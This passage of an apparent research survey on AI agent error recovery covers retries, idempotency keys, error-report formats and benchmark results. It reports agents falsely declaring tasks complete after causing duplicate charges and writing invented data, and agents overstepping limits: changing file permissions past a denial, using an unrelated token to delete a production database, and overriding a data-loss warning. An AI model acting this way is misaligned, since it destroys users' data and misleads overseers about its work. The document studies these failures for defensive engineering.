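An agent that checks the list before it resends will avoid the double charge in the second row, but it will still cause one in the third because the first charge isn't on the list yet.

With an idempotency key, the agent doesn't need to know which row applies. Before the first attempt, the agent or its harness creates an identifier for the payment, such as "invoice-1047", and sends it with the request. The service stores the identifier with the outcome. If another request has the same identifier, the service returns the stored outcome without charging the card. In the third row, the first request the service handles charges the card, and the other has no effect.

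The key has to identify the payment, not the attempt. If the agent creates a new key for the retry, the service treats it as a second payment. If the agent reuses the old key for next month's invoice, the service may treat that as a repeat and charge nothing. The payment company Stripe catches some of these mistakes by rejecting a repeated key when the request details have changed.

### How often agents duplicate a write

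Woo and colleagues warn against blind retries and cite *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026), which measured the damage. Li built a sandbox of six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment, and recorded every operation that took effect. Across 25,930 runs with nine models, Li counted how often something that should have happened once happened more than once.

| What went wrong | Six strongest models | Two weaker models |
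|---|---|---|
| The operation succeeded, but the reply was lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| The operation succeeded, but the service reported an error | 8% | 47% |
| The request was still in progress at the timeout | 56% | about 70% |
| The network delivered one request twice | 74% | 75% |

The strongest models nearly always checked for a completed operation before resending a request. When only the reply was lost, they found the operation complete and didn't resend. When the request was still in progress, they found nothing and sent it again. In the last row, the agent received a normal confirmation, so it had no failure to diagnose.

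Waiting before the check didn't help in the way agents did it. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending a slow request still created a duplicate. Almost all of them relied on a search that ran behind the real state of the service, and they waited only as long as the documented lag. A safe wait, counted from the first request, is

$$t = \Delta + \lambda$$

where Δ is the longest a request can take and λ is the lag of the search. The slow requests took 90 seconds, so with a lag of 120 seconds an agent would have needed to wait three and a half minutes.

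Few services publish a value for Δ. Li proved that without one, an agent that always resends lost requests will sometimes resend slow ones too, however much it checks, because a slow request looks exactly like a lost one until it completes. When Li let the delay vary between 40 seconds and two hours, agents required to wait an hour before checking still created duplicates in 16% of runs, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes. With keys available, 8% of runs had duplicates and the average run took less than a minute.

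In the original sandbox, only billing and one social media service accepted keys. Li then added support for them to every operation that was unsafe to repeat and described them in the tools' documentation. Agents used them in 98% of runs, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries of slow requests that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key on the retry, for example by adding "-retry1".

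Automatic retries did the most damage. Many software libraries resend a failed request before the model sees any error. When Li added this behaviour, with up to three retries, every lost reply led to a duplicate action that the model could not prevent. The share of runs in which everything happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

Being able to check whether an operation went through can make an agent less safe. Among the strongest models, agents duplicated an operation in 28% to 31% of runs when they could look it up afterwards, compared with 13% when they couldn't. When they couldn't look it up, they mostly asked a human operator, who could see what had happened. The operations also differed, so the comparison is rough.

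Agents seldom told the user about the damage. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, they finished by reporting the task as completed. Li instructed agents to perform every action exactly once, which made them more careful than they might be in ordinary work. Without that instruction, the duplicate rate rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a check could resolve. These rates cover only runs in which a fault occurred, and the study doesn't measure how often real services time out.

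### Permission to change permissions

For the RetryRealistic test, Kaynar and colleagues used 24 tasks in which agents could change file permissions. In runs where DeepSeek-V4 had been denied access to a file, it answered correctly 81.9% of the time, up from 9.7% when it couldn't change permissions. Llama-3.1-8B hardly improved, from zero to 4.2%.

Changing the permission was the right repair here because the researchers had planted the refusal as a fault. On a company's machine, the same refusal, with the same error message, might protect salary records. The test graded only the final answer, so it can't show whether the agents considered that the refusal might be deliberate. A more capable agent can remove more obstacles, so it can do more damage when it misjudges why an obstacle is there. The changed permission can also remain after the run, leaving a file open to people who were never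 meant to read it.

### A credential mismatch at PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Crane, describes how a coding agent deleted the company's live database in April 2026. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor. It was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into mismatched login credentials.

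The agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the system. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send the deletion request. The volume held the live database and backups, and that single request deleted them all in nine seconds.

Crane's account doesn't include the original error message, so it is hard to tell whether the agent misdiagnosed the mismatch. Some database software sets its password only when it creates an empty database, and developers sometimes delete a test database's storage to clear a mismatch. If that applied here, which Crane doesn't say, the agent may have understood the fault and chosen a repair that suits a disposable database, but made a mode error about which database it was deleting.

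When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This fits the facts but is weak evidence of the agent's reasons, because the agent wrote it with the outcome already in its context and in answer to a question that implied blame. The deletion request and the token's location are better evidence, but they show only what the agent did.

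Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirming the deletion and writing that Railway had since recovered all the data, which Tom's Hardware also reported. By then Crane had restored a three-month-old backup and spent a day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records and emails. Crane says Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do, whereas Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed but admits that the setup process made it easy to create one with full access. Neither Cursor nor Anthropic appears to have published a reply.

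In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, another Railway customer, johanstivenrengifo, reported asking Railway's built-in agent to analyse a connection error. The agent deleted the database and its disk, which held about 400 MB of backups, and started over with an empty database. A new database may well accept connections, so the agent could have taken this for a successful repair. Railway didn't reply in the thread, which the customer later marked as solved, so the account rests on one short post. Abdelwahab says the built-in agent presents destructive changes for review first, but the customer doesn't mention whether they approved one.

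### A folder that was never created

In 2025, the product manager Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. The agent couldn't rename the folder because it was working inside that folder. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the agent correctly recognised this and suggested a sensible workaround: create the new folder first, then move the files.

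An agent's command to create a folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked and tried to move files there. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* records that the moves overwrote all but one of the files. This can happen because moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist may instead give the file the folder's name, so each file replaces the one before it.

So the agent diagnosed the first failure correctly but missed the second, and that caused the damage. Gupta's account, *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files* (posted by anuraag2601), quotes the agent's later explanation that the command "likely failed silently". The agent was guessing, and it may have overlooked an error message. Listing the new folder before the first move would have shown that it was missing. Google does not appear to have published a reply.

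### Limits that don't depend on the diagnosis

Agents will sometimes get the cause wrong, so some protection has to work even when they do. The simplest is a cap on retries. Woo and colleagues mention a plugin for Google's agent toolkit that retries a failed tool up to three times. A cap limits waste better than it prevents harm, because a single retry can charge a card twice. It also makes agents give up on faults that would have cleared with more retries. In RetryRealistic, each retry of a transient fault works half the time, so a cap of one retry would leave half of these faults unresolved, and a cap of three would leave one in eight.

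Reversible operations protect against more kinds of mistake. Railway's website already waited 48 hours before deleting a volume, but its API, which the PocketOS agent used, deleted volumes immediately. After the incident, Railway added the same delay to the API. The delay makes the host store unwanted data for longer, which is a nuisance when someone needs to erase personal records promptly. Scripts that relied on immediate deletion also have to change. Some actions can't really be undone. Nobody can recall an email that a customer has read, and Li counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate because the customer still paid twice for a while.

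Backups help only if the agent's login can't delete them. PocketOS had backups on the same volume as its data, and they disappeared from view along with it. Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of disasters. These copies cost money, and a person with separate access has to restore them. Anything newer than the last copy is lost, which for PocketOS would have meant three months of bookings.

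A narrower token, such as one that worked only in staging, would have prevented the PocketOS deletion. But an agent with narrow access is refused more often, and it may mistake any refusal for a fault.

Requiring confirmation before deletion works only if the agent can't give the confirmation itself. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) explains that when Prisma, a tool for managing databases, stopped a command with a warning about data loss, the message used to name the option that would override it. In one case the article describes, an agent that was asked to change one field dropped 87 tables. The agent treated the warning as one more error to clear, although it was a deliberate limit. Newer versions of Prisma refuse the most destructive commands from an agent until a person agrees, and in July 2026 Prisma extended this check to the option that accepts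 data loss (Prisma, 2026).

A tool can ask for confirmation only when it detects the danger. Later that month, a developer let Claude Opus 5 repair the structure of a live database. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) recounts that the agent ran a Prisma command that compares two versions of a database's structure. The command needs a disposable "shadow" database, which it wipes without asking, and the agent gave it the live database's address instead. *Incident 1676* (AI Incident Database, 2026) records the loss of all 22 tables, though the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. The accounts describe no error that prompted the agent to do this, so it looks like a mode error rather than a misdiagnosed failure.

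Madden's answer is to remove the dangerous features. Prisma 8 has no shadow database and no command to reset a database. Madden works on the product and is promoting it, but concedes that no tool can stop an agent that has the database password from connecting directly.

Confirmation also takes people's time. The operator in Li's sandbox needed 15 simulated minutes to answer each question, and someone who approves dozens of harmless requests a day may stop reading them. A safeguard can also make the agent less careful. Li tested one that told the model it would check for an existing operation before any repeat. When requests were slow, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator for help in 3% of runs instead of 12%. Its duplicates rose from 50% to 71%, because the safeguard couldn't detect requests in progress either.

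## What an error report should say

A clearer error report might prevent some wrong diagnoses, while safeguards such as narrow permissions limit the damage from others. To identify the cause of a failure, an agent needs to know which component failed and what evidence supports that. To respond safely, it also needs to know whether the operation took effect, whether a retry can help and what it is allowed to do next. Without this information, it may repeat a payment that already went through or try to fix a limit that was set on purpose.

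In the invoice case, suppose the test machine returns only "exit code 1". A fuller version, with invented details, might look like this:

| What the agent needs | Entry in the error report |
|---|---|
| What failed | 11 of 240 tests timed out while connecting to the database at 10.0.4.17. The other 229 passed. |
| Whether it took effect | No connection opened, so these 11 tests wrote nothing to the database. |
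| Whether a retry can help | Unlikely unless something changes. Three attempts over two minutes all timed out. |
| Evidence | A connection attempt that used none of the project's code also timed out. The same 11 tests fail on the code from before the patch. |
| What remains unknown | Whether the address is wrong, the server is down or someone has blocked the connection on purpose. |
| What the agent may do next | Keep the patch and describe it as untested against the database. Ask the machine's administrator to check the address. Leave the machine's settings alone. |

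The test program already has the information for the first two rows. To get the evidence, the harness has to make a separate connection attempt and run a control test. Only the people responsible for the machine can decide what the agent may change.

The entries leave the cause open, even though the address is wrong, because a stopped server or a blocked network can produce the same timeout. They also leave open whether the patch is correct, because none of the 11 tests got far enough to check it.

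### What existing conventions carry

HTTP status codes roughly indicate where a problem lies. Codes that start with 4 indicate a problem with the client's request, and codes that start with 5 indicate a problem on the server. But an agent can receive a 4xx code without having made a mistake. A 403 may come from a deliberate limit, and a 401, which means the server requires a login, may appear only because an earlier login has expired.

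In 2023, the IETF, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published a more detailed format called problem details. *RFC 9457*, by Nottingham, Wilde and Dalal, defines five standard fields: the type of problem, its HTTP status, a title, a detailed explanation and an identifier for the particular occurrence. Services can add their own fields, so this format could hold every row of the invoice example, but a client would have to know in advance what the extra fields mean.

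The Model Context Protocol's error flag, isError, only marks a result as failed. The protocol's rules apply the same flag to failures of an outside service, invalid arguments and breaches of business rules. These correspond roughly to environment faults, the agent's own errors and deliberate limits.

| What the agent needs | HTTP status code | Problem details | Model Context Protocol flag |
|---|---|---|---|
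| What failed | The request or the server, roughly | A type of problem | Only in accompanying text |
| Whether it took effect | Rarely | Only in an added field | Only in accompanying text |
| Whether a retry can help | Sometimes, with a suggested wait | Only in an added field | Only in accompanying text |
| Evidence | No | In the explanation | Only in accompanying text |
| What the agent may do next | No | Only in an added field | Only in accompanying text |

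Under the protocol's current revision, Model Context Protocol (2026), software that raises an error locally should make sure nobody can mistake it for an error from the other side, though there are no standard codes for common local errors yet. The revision also lets a server list only the tools that the agent's permissions allow, so an agent that can't find a tool may have reached a deliberate limit without any error.

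In *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, Mehan (2026) caused 21 harmless failures on ten public servers to see what the errors contained. Most of the calls named a tool that didn't exist or supplied the wrong type of argument. Mehan then recorded what ordinary software could learn from the standard fields alone and what a reader could learn from the fields and text together.

| Information about the failure | From standard fields | With the text |
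|---|---|---|
| That the call failed | 18 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| A broad response, such as correcting the request | 8 | 19 |
| The cause | 0 | 19 |
| The part that needs repair | 0 | 18 |
| A complete corrected request | 0 | 0 |
| Whether and when a repeat is safe | 0 | 0 |

Servers marked the three failures missing from the first row as successes and mentioned the failure only in the text. An agent can read the text, so the gap between the columns matters most for harnesses and automatic retries. The last row matters for agents too, because no server indicated whether repeating the call was safe. But Mehan avoided causing timeouts, overloads or half-finished writes, where a server has most reason to include that information. The sample is also small, and Mehan was the only person who classified the failures.

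Some projects add their own recovery information to error reports. For example, Mehan describes an advertising protocol, AdCP, that sends recovery categories and retry limits inside Model Context Protocol results. Other services don't have to include these details, so a general-purpose client can't assume they will be there.

### Telling the agent what it can do

*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) tested which parts of an error message help a model recover. Two models played 50 text adventure games that each took two steps to win. The model wrote a plan of up to four commands, and a program ran it from the start of the game. If a command was impossible, such as opening a chest that was already open, the model received feedback and could try again, up to four attempts in total.

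| Feedback | Games won by Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Games won by Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The original error message | 14 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| The position and wording of the failed command | 18 | 9 |
| The same, plus up to 12 possible commands, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same, plus up to 12 possible commands, in labelled fields | 36 | 29 |

Listing the possible commands accounted for most of the improvement, and the format made almost no difference. The result is weaker evidence about the value of locating an error, because the original message already gave the failed command's position ("Command 1 is not admissible"). On a subset of 15 games, models given only the original message, without the list, won no more games with eight attempts than with four.

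Few real tools can list every valid request the way a game can list every legal command. In such small games, the list may also have contained the winning move quite often. Every failure was the model's own error, so the models never had to decide whether the game was broken.

*Outcome Monitors*, published in August 2026, tried a similar approach with silent faults. Its software learns rules from fault-free runs of other tasks and keeps only those that held in every example. For example, a price is always positive, and the flight number in a reply matches the one in the request. When a later result breaks a rule, the agent still receives it, along with a note that names the broken rule and lists tools that might provide the information. The agent can ignore the note. In one case, a weather tool returned a temperature as text instead of a number, and the note listed that tool and a second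 weather tool.

When four models each attempted 80 of ToolMaze's harder tasks, the notes raised the number of completed runs from 35 of 320 (10.9%) to 90 (28.1%). In 62 cases a model completed a task only with the notes, and in 7 cases only without them. After receiving a note, agents switched to a listed alternative 48.6% of the time and retried the same tool 14.0% of the time.

Further tests suggest that the list of tools mattered more than the explanation. In one, the software attached a general warning to every result, whether or not the result broke a rule. Agents completed 29 of 114 runs without the warning, 30 with the warning alone, and 43 when it also included the list. In another test, agents completed 43 of 114 runs with a general warning and the list, and 40 with a note that named the broken rule. These tests could easily have missed a difference of less than about 18 percentage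 points, so naming the broken rule may still help somewhat.

Mehan found the same pattern in a small test in which two very small models had to choose a response to each of the 21 failures. Llama 3.2, with 3.2 billion parameters, chose correctly 39 times out of 105 when the message included a code for the cause, and 42 times when it didn't. When the message included the right response, the model chose correctly 95 or 105 times, depending on the wording, but that mostly measures whether a model follows instructions.

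None of these studies recorded what the agents thought had gone wrong. An agent that switches to a listed tool can finish the task without knowing why the first tool failed. The results also make it more plausible that Tian and colleagues' hints worked because they included a remedy. A list of alternatives may be enough for completing a task, but an agent deciding whether to rewrite a patch or distrust earlier results still needs to know what failed.

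### When the raw error is enough

More elaborate messages don't always help. *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?* (Prokopiou, Aidinis and colleagues, 2026) studies models that translate questions into Cypher, a query language for databases that store records and the links between them. When a query failed, the system asked the model to correct it. One version gave the model the database's own error message, and the other gave it a hint that another model call had written using the database's structure.

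Across 1,917 corrections by six models, the result exactly matched the correct one 20.9% of the time with hints and 19.9% with raw errors. In one example, a model used YEAR(), which exists in another query language but not in Cypher. A hint adds little once an error message identifies an unknown function.

Prokopiou and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from detecting a failure and trying again, and that the wording of the feedback matters little. But they didn't test a retry with no error message, so the raw error text may have contributed a good deal. They also examined only faulty queries on a working database. Database errors can usually show what is wrong with a query, but a test machine may return only "exit code 1", which doesn't identify the cause. Richer messages are therefore most likely to help when they add information the agent doesn't have and can't easily get.

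### Putting the information in the tool

A tool can also provide this information before anything goes wrong. In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) examined 142 failed runs, then changed the tools but not the agents. The command for changing folders reported the new folder and its contents. A search of patient records reported how many records existed and how many it had returned. An airline booking included a note on whether the rules allowed the customer to change it. These changes let the agent see a hidden mode, an incomplete result or a deliberate limit before acting on a wrong assumption.

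Average success rates rose by between 6.7% and 12.5%, depending on the type of work. The average gain was 11.8% on the tasks Song and colleagues had studied to design the changes and 7.0% on new tasks. The agents used GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3, all released in 2025.

The folder change comes close to the test needed for the website agent's mistake. In 30 file tasks with GPT-4.1, failures caused by the agent losing track of its location fell from three to one. This is encouraging, but the sample is very small, and Song and colleagues had already studied these tasks. We also can't tell from the overall gains how much clearer messages helped, because the new tools also sorted results, checked rules and combined calls for the agent.

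More information can create new problems. In 30 medical tasks with GPT-4.1, failures to find the necessary records fell from ten to none. But agents retrieved so much more that four tasks failed because they reached the limit on turns or text, which had not happened before. The cost of the medical tasks rose by 29% to 33%.

### Withholding a suspect value

Dip and colleagues found with their miscounting catalogue that some agents repeat a suspect value even when it comes with a warning. Their harness, SilentGuard, therefore controls whether the agent receives such a value. When a result breaks a rule, SilentGuard sends the same call again. If the second result also breaks the rule, it either withholds the value or passes it on with a warning.

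The choice depends on how likely the rule is to raise a false alarm. Some rules hold for any service that works correctly, such as the requirement that two complementary counts add up to the total. The harness treats their false-alarm rate as zero. For a rule learned from n fault-free examples, it estimates the rate as

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

and withholds the value only if this is 1% or less. A rule that held in 50 examples has an estimated rate of 1.9%, so breaking it leads only to a warning. None of the learned rules in the study had enough examples to justify withholding a value.

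Dip and colleagues tested seven open-weight models and found wrong answers in 74.0% of faulty runs without protection, 70.1% with a warning and 1.7% when the harness withheld the value. Withholding the value also reduced correct answers from 16.4% to 2.4%, because agents mostly replied that they couldn't determine the count. That reply is safer than a false number but doesn't complete the task. On fault-free tasks, accuracy stayed at 84.9%.

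SilentGuard helped agents recover when it could turn a silent fault into an explicit one. Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation for nine real research databases with one filter name slightly wrong. The harness compared each request with the service's published list of parameters and rejected any name that wasn't on it, which gave the agent a name to correct. Correct answers rose from 3.5% to 69.5%, and wrong ones fell from 89.8% to 21.3%.

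### When the label is wrong

A component often can't detect why it failed, as with the timeout in the invoice example. If the test machine labelled that failure "temporary" without evidence, the agent might keep retrying for a long time. The vaguer "exit code 1" at least gives the agent a reason to investigate.

Woo and colleagues measured how often such labels are right. Their software classified errors by their wording and attached advice, for example that a retry should succeed. It gave correct advice for 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors, wrong advice for 3.9%, and no advice for the remaining 66.3%. About one in nine pieces of advice was therefore wrong. Even when the label is right, Woo and colleagues would limit retry advice to calls that are safe to repeat.

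Accurate labels seem valuable. Agents given advice based on the exact type of planted fault succeeded 17 to 19 percentage points more often than agents given the automatic advice. The two groups' advice also differed in form, so the label may not explain the whole gap. And a real component can seldom identify its own fault with such certainty.

Dip and colleagues tested a version of their harness that tried to repair a suspect count by calculating it another way. Over 216 tasks with six new types of fault, it marked 49 repaired counts as verified although they were wrong. A user couldn't have told them apart from the correct ones.

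One remedy is to separate what a component observed from what it inferred, as the invoice example does by listing what remains unknown. Ray and Goyal recommend that software checking an agent's work report only what it has confirmed. Mehan adds that a client should check a server's claim that a retry is safe against its own records and permissions before trusting it.

The agent can then treat a label as evidence rather than proof. Suppose a test machine gives the label "environment fault" to 80% of environment faults and 10% of the agent's own errors. The label multiplies the odds of an environment fault by eight, which raises the probability in the earlier worked example from 0.25 to 0.73. If the machine gives that label to 40% of the agent's own errors, the probability rises only to 0.40, though an agent that took the label as proof would be certain of an environment fault in both cases.

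Warnings can also cast doubt on correct results. The software in *Outcome Monitors* flagged 1.39% of fault-free results. At that rate, an agent that receives ten such results has about a 13% chance of at least one false alarm. In a separate test, false alarms occurred in 14 of 114 fault-free runs. The warnings had no net effect on success in that test: five tasks succeeded only with them and five only without them. Under the study's most pessimistic estimates, the warnings would do more good than harm only if at least 32% of runs contained a fault.

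Rules that work for one type of fault may be useless for another. When Dip and colleagues tried the same kind of learned rules on their catalogue, the rules flagged 3.5% of faulty runs and 6.2% of fault-free ones, so a warning was no sign that a count was wrong. In another test, warnings based on their own count check lowered the accuracy of three GPT-5.6 models on fault-free tasks from 92.1% to 71.8%. When the harness withheld suspect values instead, accuracy was 98.1%. Dip and colleagues don't explain why the warnings lowered accuracy so much.

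An empty result is especially easy to mislabel. Prokopiou and colleagues' system treated one as a failed query and prompted the model to loosen its search. But an empty result was the right answer for 230 of the 1,917 corrected queries. Loosening the search could turn a correct answer into a wrong one, and one of the benchmark's main measures would give the wrong answer a full score. A safer message would say that the query ran and found nothing, and leave open whether anything had failed.

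## Where the report appears and what stays in the history

A model can act differently on the same error report depending on where the report appears. Woo and colleagues tested this with 13 open-weight models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. They wrote one sentence of advice for each kind of error that had a clear remedy, then varied where the advice appeared and whether the failed call stayed in the history.

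A harness labels each message it sends to a model as coming from the user, the model itself or a tool. An error is normally sent as a tool result. Woo and colleagues compared this arrangement with four others.

| Form | Failed call and its error | Where the advice appears |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Kept | Nowhere |
| Advice in the result | Kept | At the end of the tool's error message |
| Replacement note | Removed | In a note at the end of the user's earlier message |
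| New turn, failure kept | Kept | In a note in a new user message |
| New turn, failure removed | Removed | In a note in a new user message |

The note repeats the call and its error, so the model still has both after the original exchange disappears. Software writes the note, but it is labeled as coming from the user.

### What models do without advice

The first experiment used 60 invented scenarios with read-only tools, such as a flight tracker and a restaurant menu. The table shows how often six models chose the right next action when the history was unchanged.

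| Model | Repeated the call after a transient error | Corrected the call after a fixable error | Stopped after an unrecoverable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 48% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 2% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 98% | 2% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12% | 80% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30% | 13% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33% | 38% | 100% |

Retrying is the right response to a transient error, but five of the six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. The same five stopped after every unrecoverable error, though that doesn't prove good judgement. Qwen3-8B hardly ever took the right action when that meant calling the tool again, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever stopped. Neither seems to have based its decision on the kind of error. Gemma 4 did better. It usually corrected fixable errors and always stopped at unrecoverable ones, but it rarely retried after transient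 ones.

### Too few retries and too many

Other studies found agents that repeat the same call too often. Otani and colleagues found that Gemini-3-Flash repeated identical calls in 66.9% of its tasks when each search returned only its top result. One of the two models that Seah and colleagues tested made the same call three times in a row in more than a quarter of its runs. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) reports an agent that called a failing tool 12 times in a row.

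These results can all be true, partly because the studies count different things. Woo and colleagues looked at the next action after one failure, whereas Otani and colleagues counted any task that contained at least one repeat. If an agent repeats a call after only 5% of failures and meets ten failures in a task, the chance of at least one repeat is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

The repeat rate also depends on what counts as a repeat. After a fault, Kraishan's agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5% to 22.2% of trials, depending on the fault, but they used identical arguments each time in only 0.8% to 1.8%. In most of the other trials with repeated calls, the agents were trying something different with the same tool, which is often sensible.

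Repeating a call is appropriate after a temporary outage but usually pointless after a search that found nothing, so an agent can retry too little in one case and too much in the other. Long series of retries may also be uncommon. In RetryRealistic, Kaynar and colleagues found that agents retried a visibly failing call three or more times in 129 of 1,535 runs with a persistent fault, or about 8%.

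*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) found both problems in one model, Qwen3.6-27B. Agents had to learn by trial and error what commands with meaningless names did. In one version, 15% of valid calls timed out at random. After a timeout, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the call immediately 71.8% of the time, Qwen3.6-27B 17.3% and GPT-OSS 20B never. In another version, a quarter of the names changed meaning between tasks. Qwen3.6-27B made 165 calls to outdated names over 20 sessions, more than any other model, while Claude Sonnet 5 made 70.

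Some of those calls were reasonable, because an agent may have to try an old name once to discover that it has changed. Each session had four tasks after a change, and each task needed four commands, about one of which would have a new name. Trying each old name once would take about 80 calls over 20 sessions. Claude Sonnet 5 made fewer than that, but Qwen3.6-27B made about twice that number, even though it retried so seldom after timeouts.

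The instructions and the harness also affect how often agents retry. The high retry rates in ToolBench-X came from agents whose prompt told them to retry or switch tools, whereas Woo and colleagues' first scenarios had no system prompt. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* compared three harnesses. With LangChain, agents most often responded to a failed call by finishing without calling another tool (44% of responses), and they retried only 24% of the time. With MCPBench, agents mostly switched to a different tool.

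Coding agents can be much more persistent. In *Knowing When to Stop*, agents that met a temporary sandbox failure asked for human help in only 10 of 816 runs. Nine of those ten runs used the model Terra, which asked for help only when the editor was the first tool to fail, never when the command line was. Overall, agents repaired almost as many bugs with the fault (59.1%) as without it (61.3%).

A retry rate alone therefore reveals little about diagnosis. A more useful measure compares the same agent's behaviour after errors that call for different actions:

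$$d = P(\text{repeat} \mid \text{transient error}) - P(\text{no stop} \mid \text{unrecoverable error})$$

An agent that always chooses correctly scores 1, and one that ignores the kind of error scores about 0. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B both score 0 in the unchanged form, despite their opposite habits. Qwen2.5-7B scores highest of the six, at 0.37.

### A new turn that keeps the failure

Moving the error made a large difference even without advice. When Woo and colleagues removed the failed exchange and restated the error at the end of the user's message, all six models repeated the call after at least 95% of transient errors. But Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, which had always stopped after unrecoverable errors, now stopped after only 30% and 60% of them. Part of the improvement therefore came from the models repeating calls more often, whatever the error.

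Adding advice to the note fixed this for five of the models, which then chose correctly in at least 98% of cases for every kind of error. The same advice worked less reliably in the tool's result. After a transient error, it raised the share of correct choices from 33% to 100% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, but only from 0% to 8% for Qwen3-8B. As in Mehan's small test, these scores mostly measure whether a model follows instructions.

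Llama-3.1-8B was the exception. With the replacement note, it never stopped after an unrecoverable error, and in 55 of 60 cases it kept calling the tool until the conversation reached its limit. An instruction not to call any tool again had no effect. The model stopped in 59 of 60 cases when the failed exchange stayed in the history and a new user message followed it, and in 58 of 60 when the history contained three of its own failed calls.

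A second experiment with new scenarios confirmed that Llama-3.1-8B needed both a new turn and the failure kept in its history. It stopped 98% of the time with a new turn that kept the failure, and never with a new turn that removed it. The problem persisted in the larger Llama-3.3-70B, which stopped after 95% of unrecoverable errors with an unchanged history, 2% with the replacement note and 100% with the new turn that kept the failure. Woo and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the conversation, but they don't know what happens inside the model.

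Across all models, keeping the failure and adding a new turn beat the replacement note by 3.9 points for the smaller models and 5.3 for the larger ones. Without Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, the differences were −0.1 and −0.2 points. With the new turn, Qwen2.5-7B did 2.8 points worse, and Llama-3.1-8B repeated the call after 82% of transient errors instead of 100%.

On average, keeping the record of a failed call in view made these models less likely to repeat the call, although it made them more likely to do so in about 12% of cases. Gumaan's much smaller models, by contrast, were more likely to copy a failed call that stayed in view.

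Woo and colleagues also inserted errors at 30 places in real sessions of a coding agent, Qwen Code. With one smaller and one larger model, the new turn that kept the failure raised the rate of correct actions by 34.4 percentage points over the unchanged history. Its advantage over the replacement note was less certain. The smaller model was right in 55.6% of cases with the new turn and 51.1% with the note, a difference that could be chance. The larger model was right in 57.8% and 45.6%, but that gap narrowed to 6.7 points, also within the range of chance, when responses that added other calls to the correct one no longer counted.

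### Gains on one benchmark and none on another

In these experiments, the researchers knew which error they had planted. Woo and colleagues then tested their error-classifying software on ToolMaze tasks with only one route to the goal. When the software recognises the kind of error, it adds the note in a new turn.

| Fault | 7–8B models, without → with the software | 32–70B models, without → with the software |
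|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% → 60.0% | 83.0% → 86.0% |
| Explicit, transient | 2.7% → 28.3% | 45.0% → 55.0% |
| Explicit, persistent | 48.3% → 51.0% | 51.0% → 62.0% |

Success on explicit errors rose by 14.2 points for the smaller models and 10.5 points for the larger ones. In these tasks, stopping counts as success when a fault is persistent, so the smaller models' original scores of 2.7% and 48.3% fit the earlier pattern of most models stopping after any error. The software helped the smaller models mainly by getting them to retry. With transient faults, Qwen3-8B's pass rate rose from 3% to 43%.

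The software made no measurable difference on Loud/Quiet, the set of tasks from Kraishan's study. Agreement with the correct final state changed by −1.1 points for the smaller models and +0.5 for the larger ones. Kraishan had found that timeouts and renamed parameters barely lowered recovery, so there was little to gain. A missing tool did lower it, but the software classifies that error as ambiguous and gives no advice. Advice based on the exact planted fault didn't help either, so poor classification doesn't explain the result. The note also affects only one step, because the next request contains the original error again, and one better step may not change the outcome of a long task.

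The software seemed most useful when a coding agent needed data it wasn't allowed to fetch. Two Qwen3 models each attempted six tasks in which the data service always refused access. With the software, the agent made one request and reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without it, the smaller model averaged 7.7 requests and wrote a result file in 33% of runs, while the larger one averaged 3.8 requests and wrote a file in 50%. The data in those files must have been invented.

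The results were mixed when the service failed twice and then recovered. With the software, the number of tasks passed rose from three to six for the larger model and fell from three to two for the smaller one. With only six tasks per model, these results are suggestive at best.

### Rewriting a mistake

The tools in Woo and colleagues' scenarios only read data, so a failed call changed nothing and removing it from the history hid no effects. When an agent writes data, deleting the record of a call doesn't undo the change it made. Pakhomov and colleagues studied this on AgentCE-Bench, in which an agent fills the slots of a plan, such as a week of meals, by looking up the right item for each. They froze 319 unfinished runs in which an agent had entered a wrong value. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each continued from exact copies of these runs for up to 24 steps.

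Every copy had the wrong value in the plan, and only the history differed. Recovery here means the share of the next two or three empty or wrong slots that ended up right.

| History | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50.1% |
| A neutral note added | 50.6% |
| A truthful note added that gives the correct value | 65.8% |
| The mistake rewritten as the correct action | 43.7% |

The truthful note raised recovery by 15 points over a neutral note of the same length. Rewriting the mistake lowered recovery by 6 points, although the rewritten history also contained the correct value. If the models had only been copying values they could see, the rewritten history would have helped.

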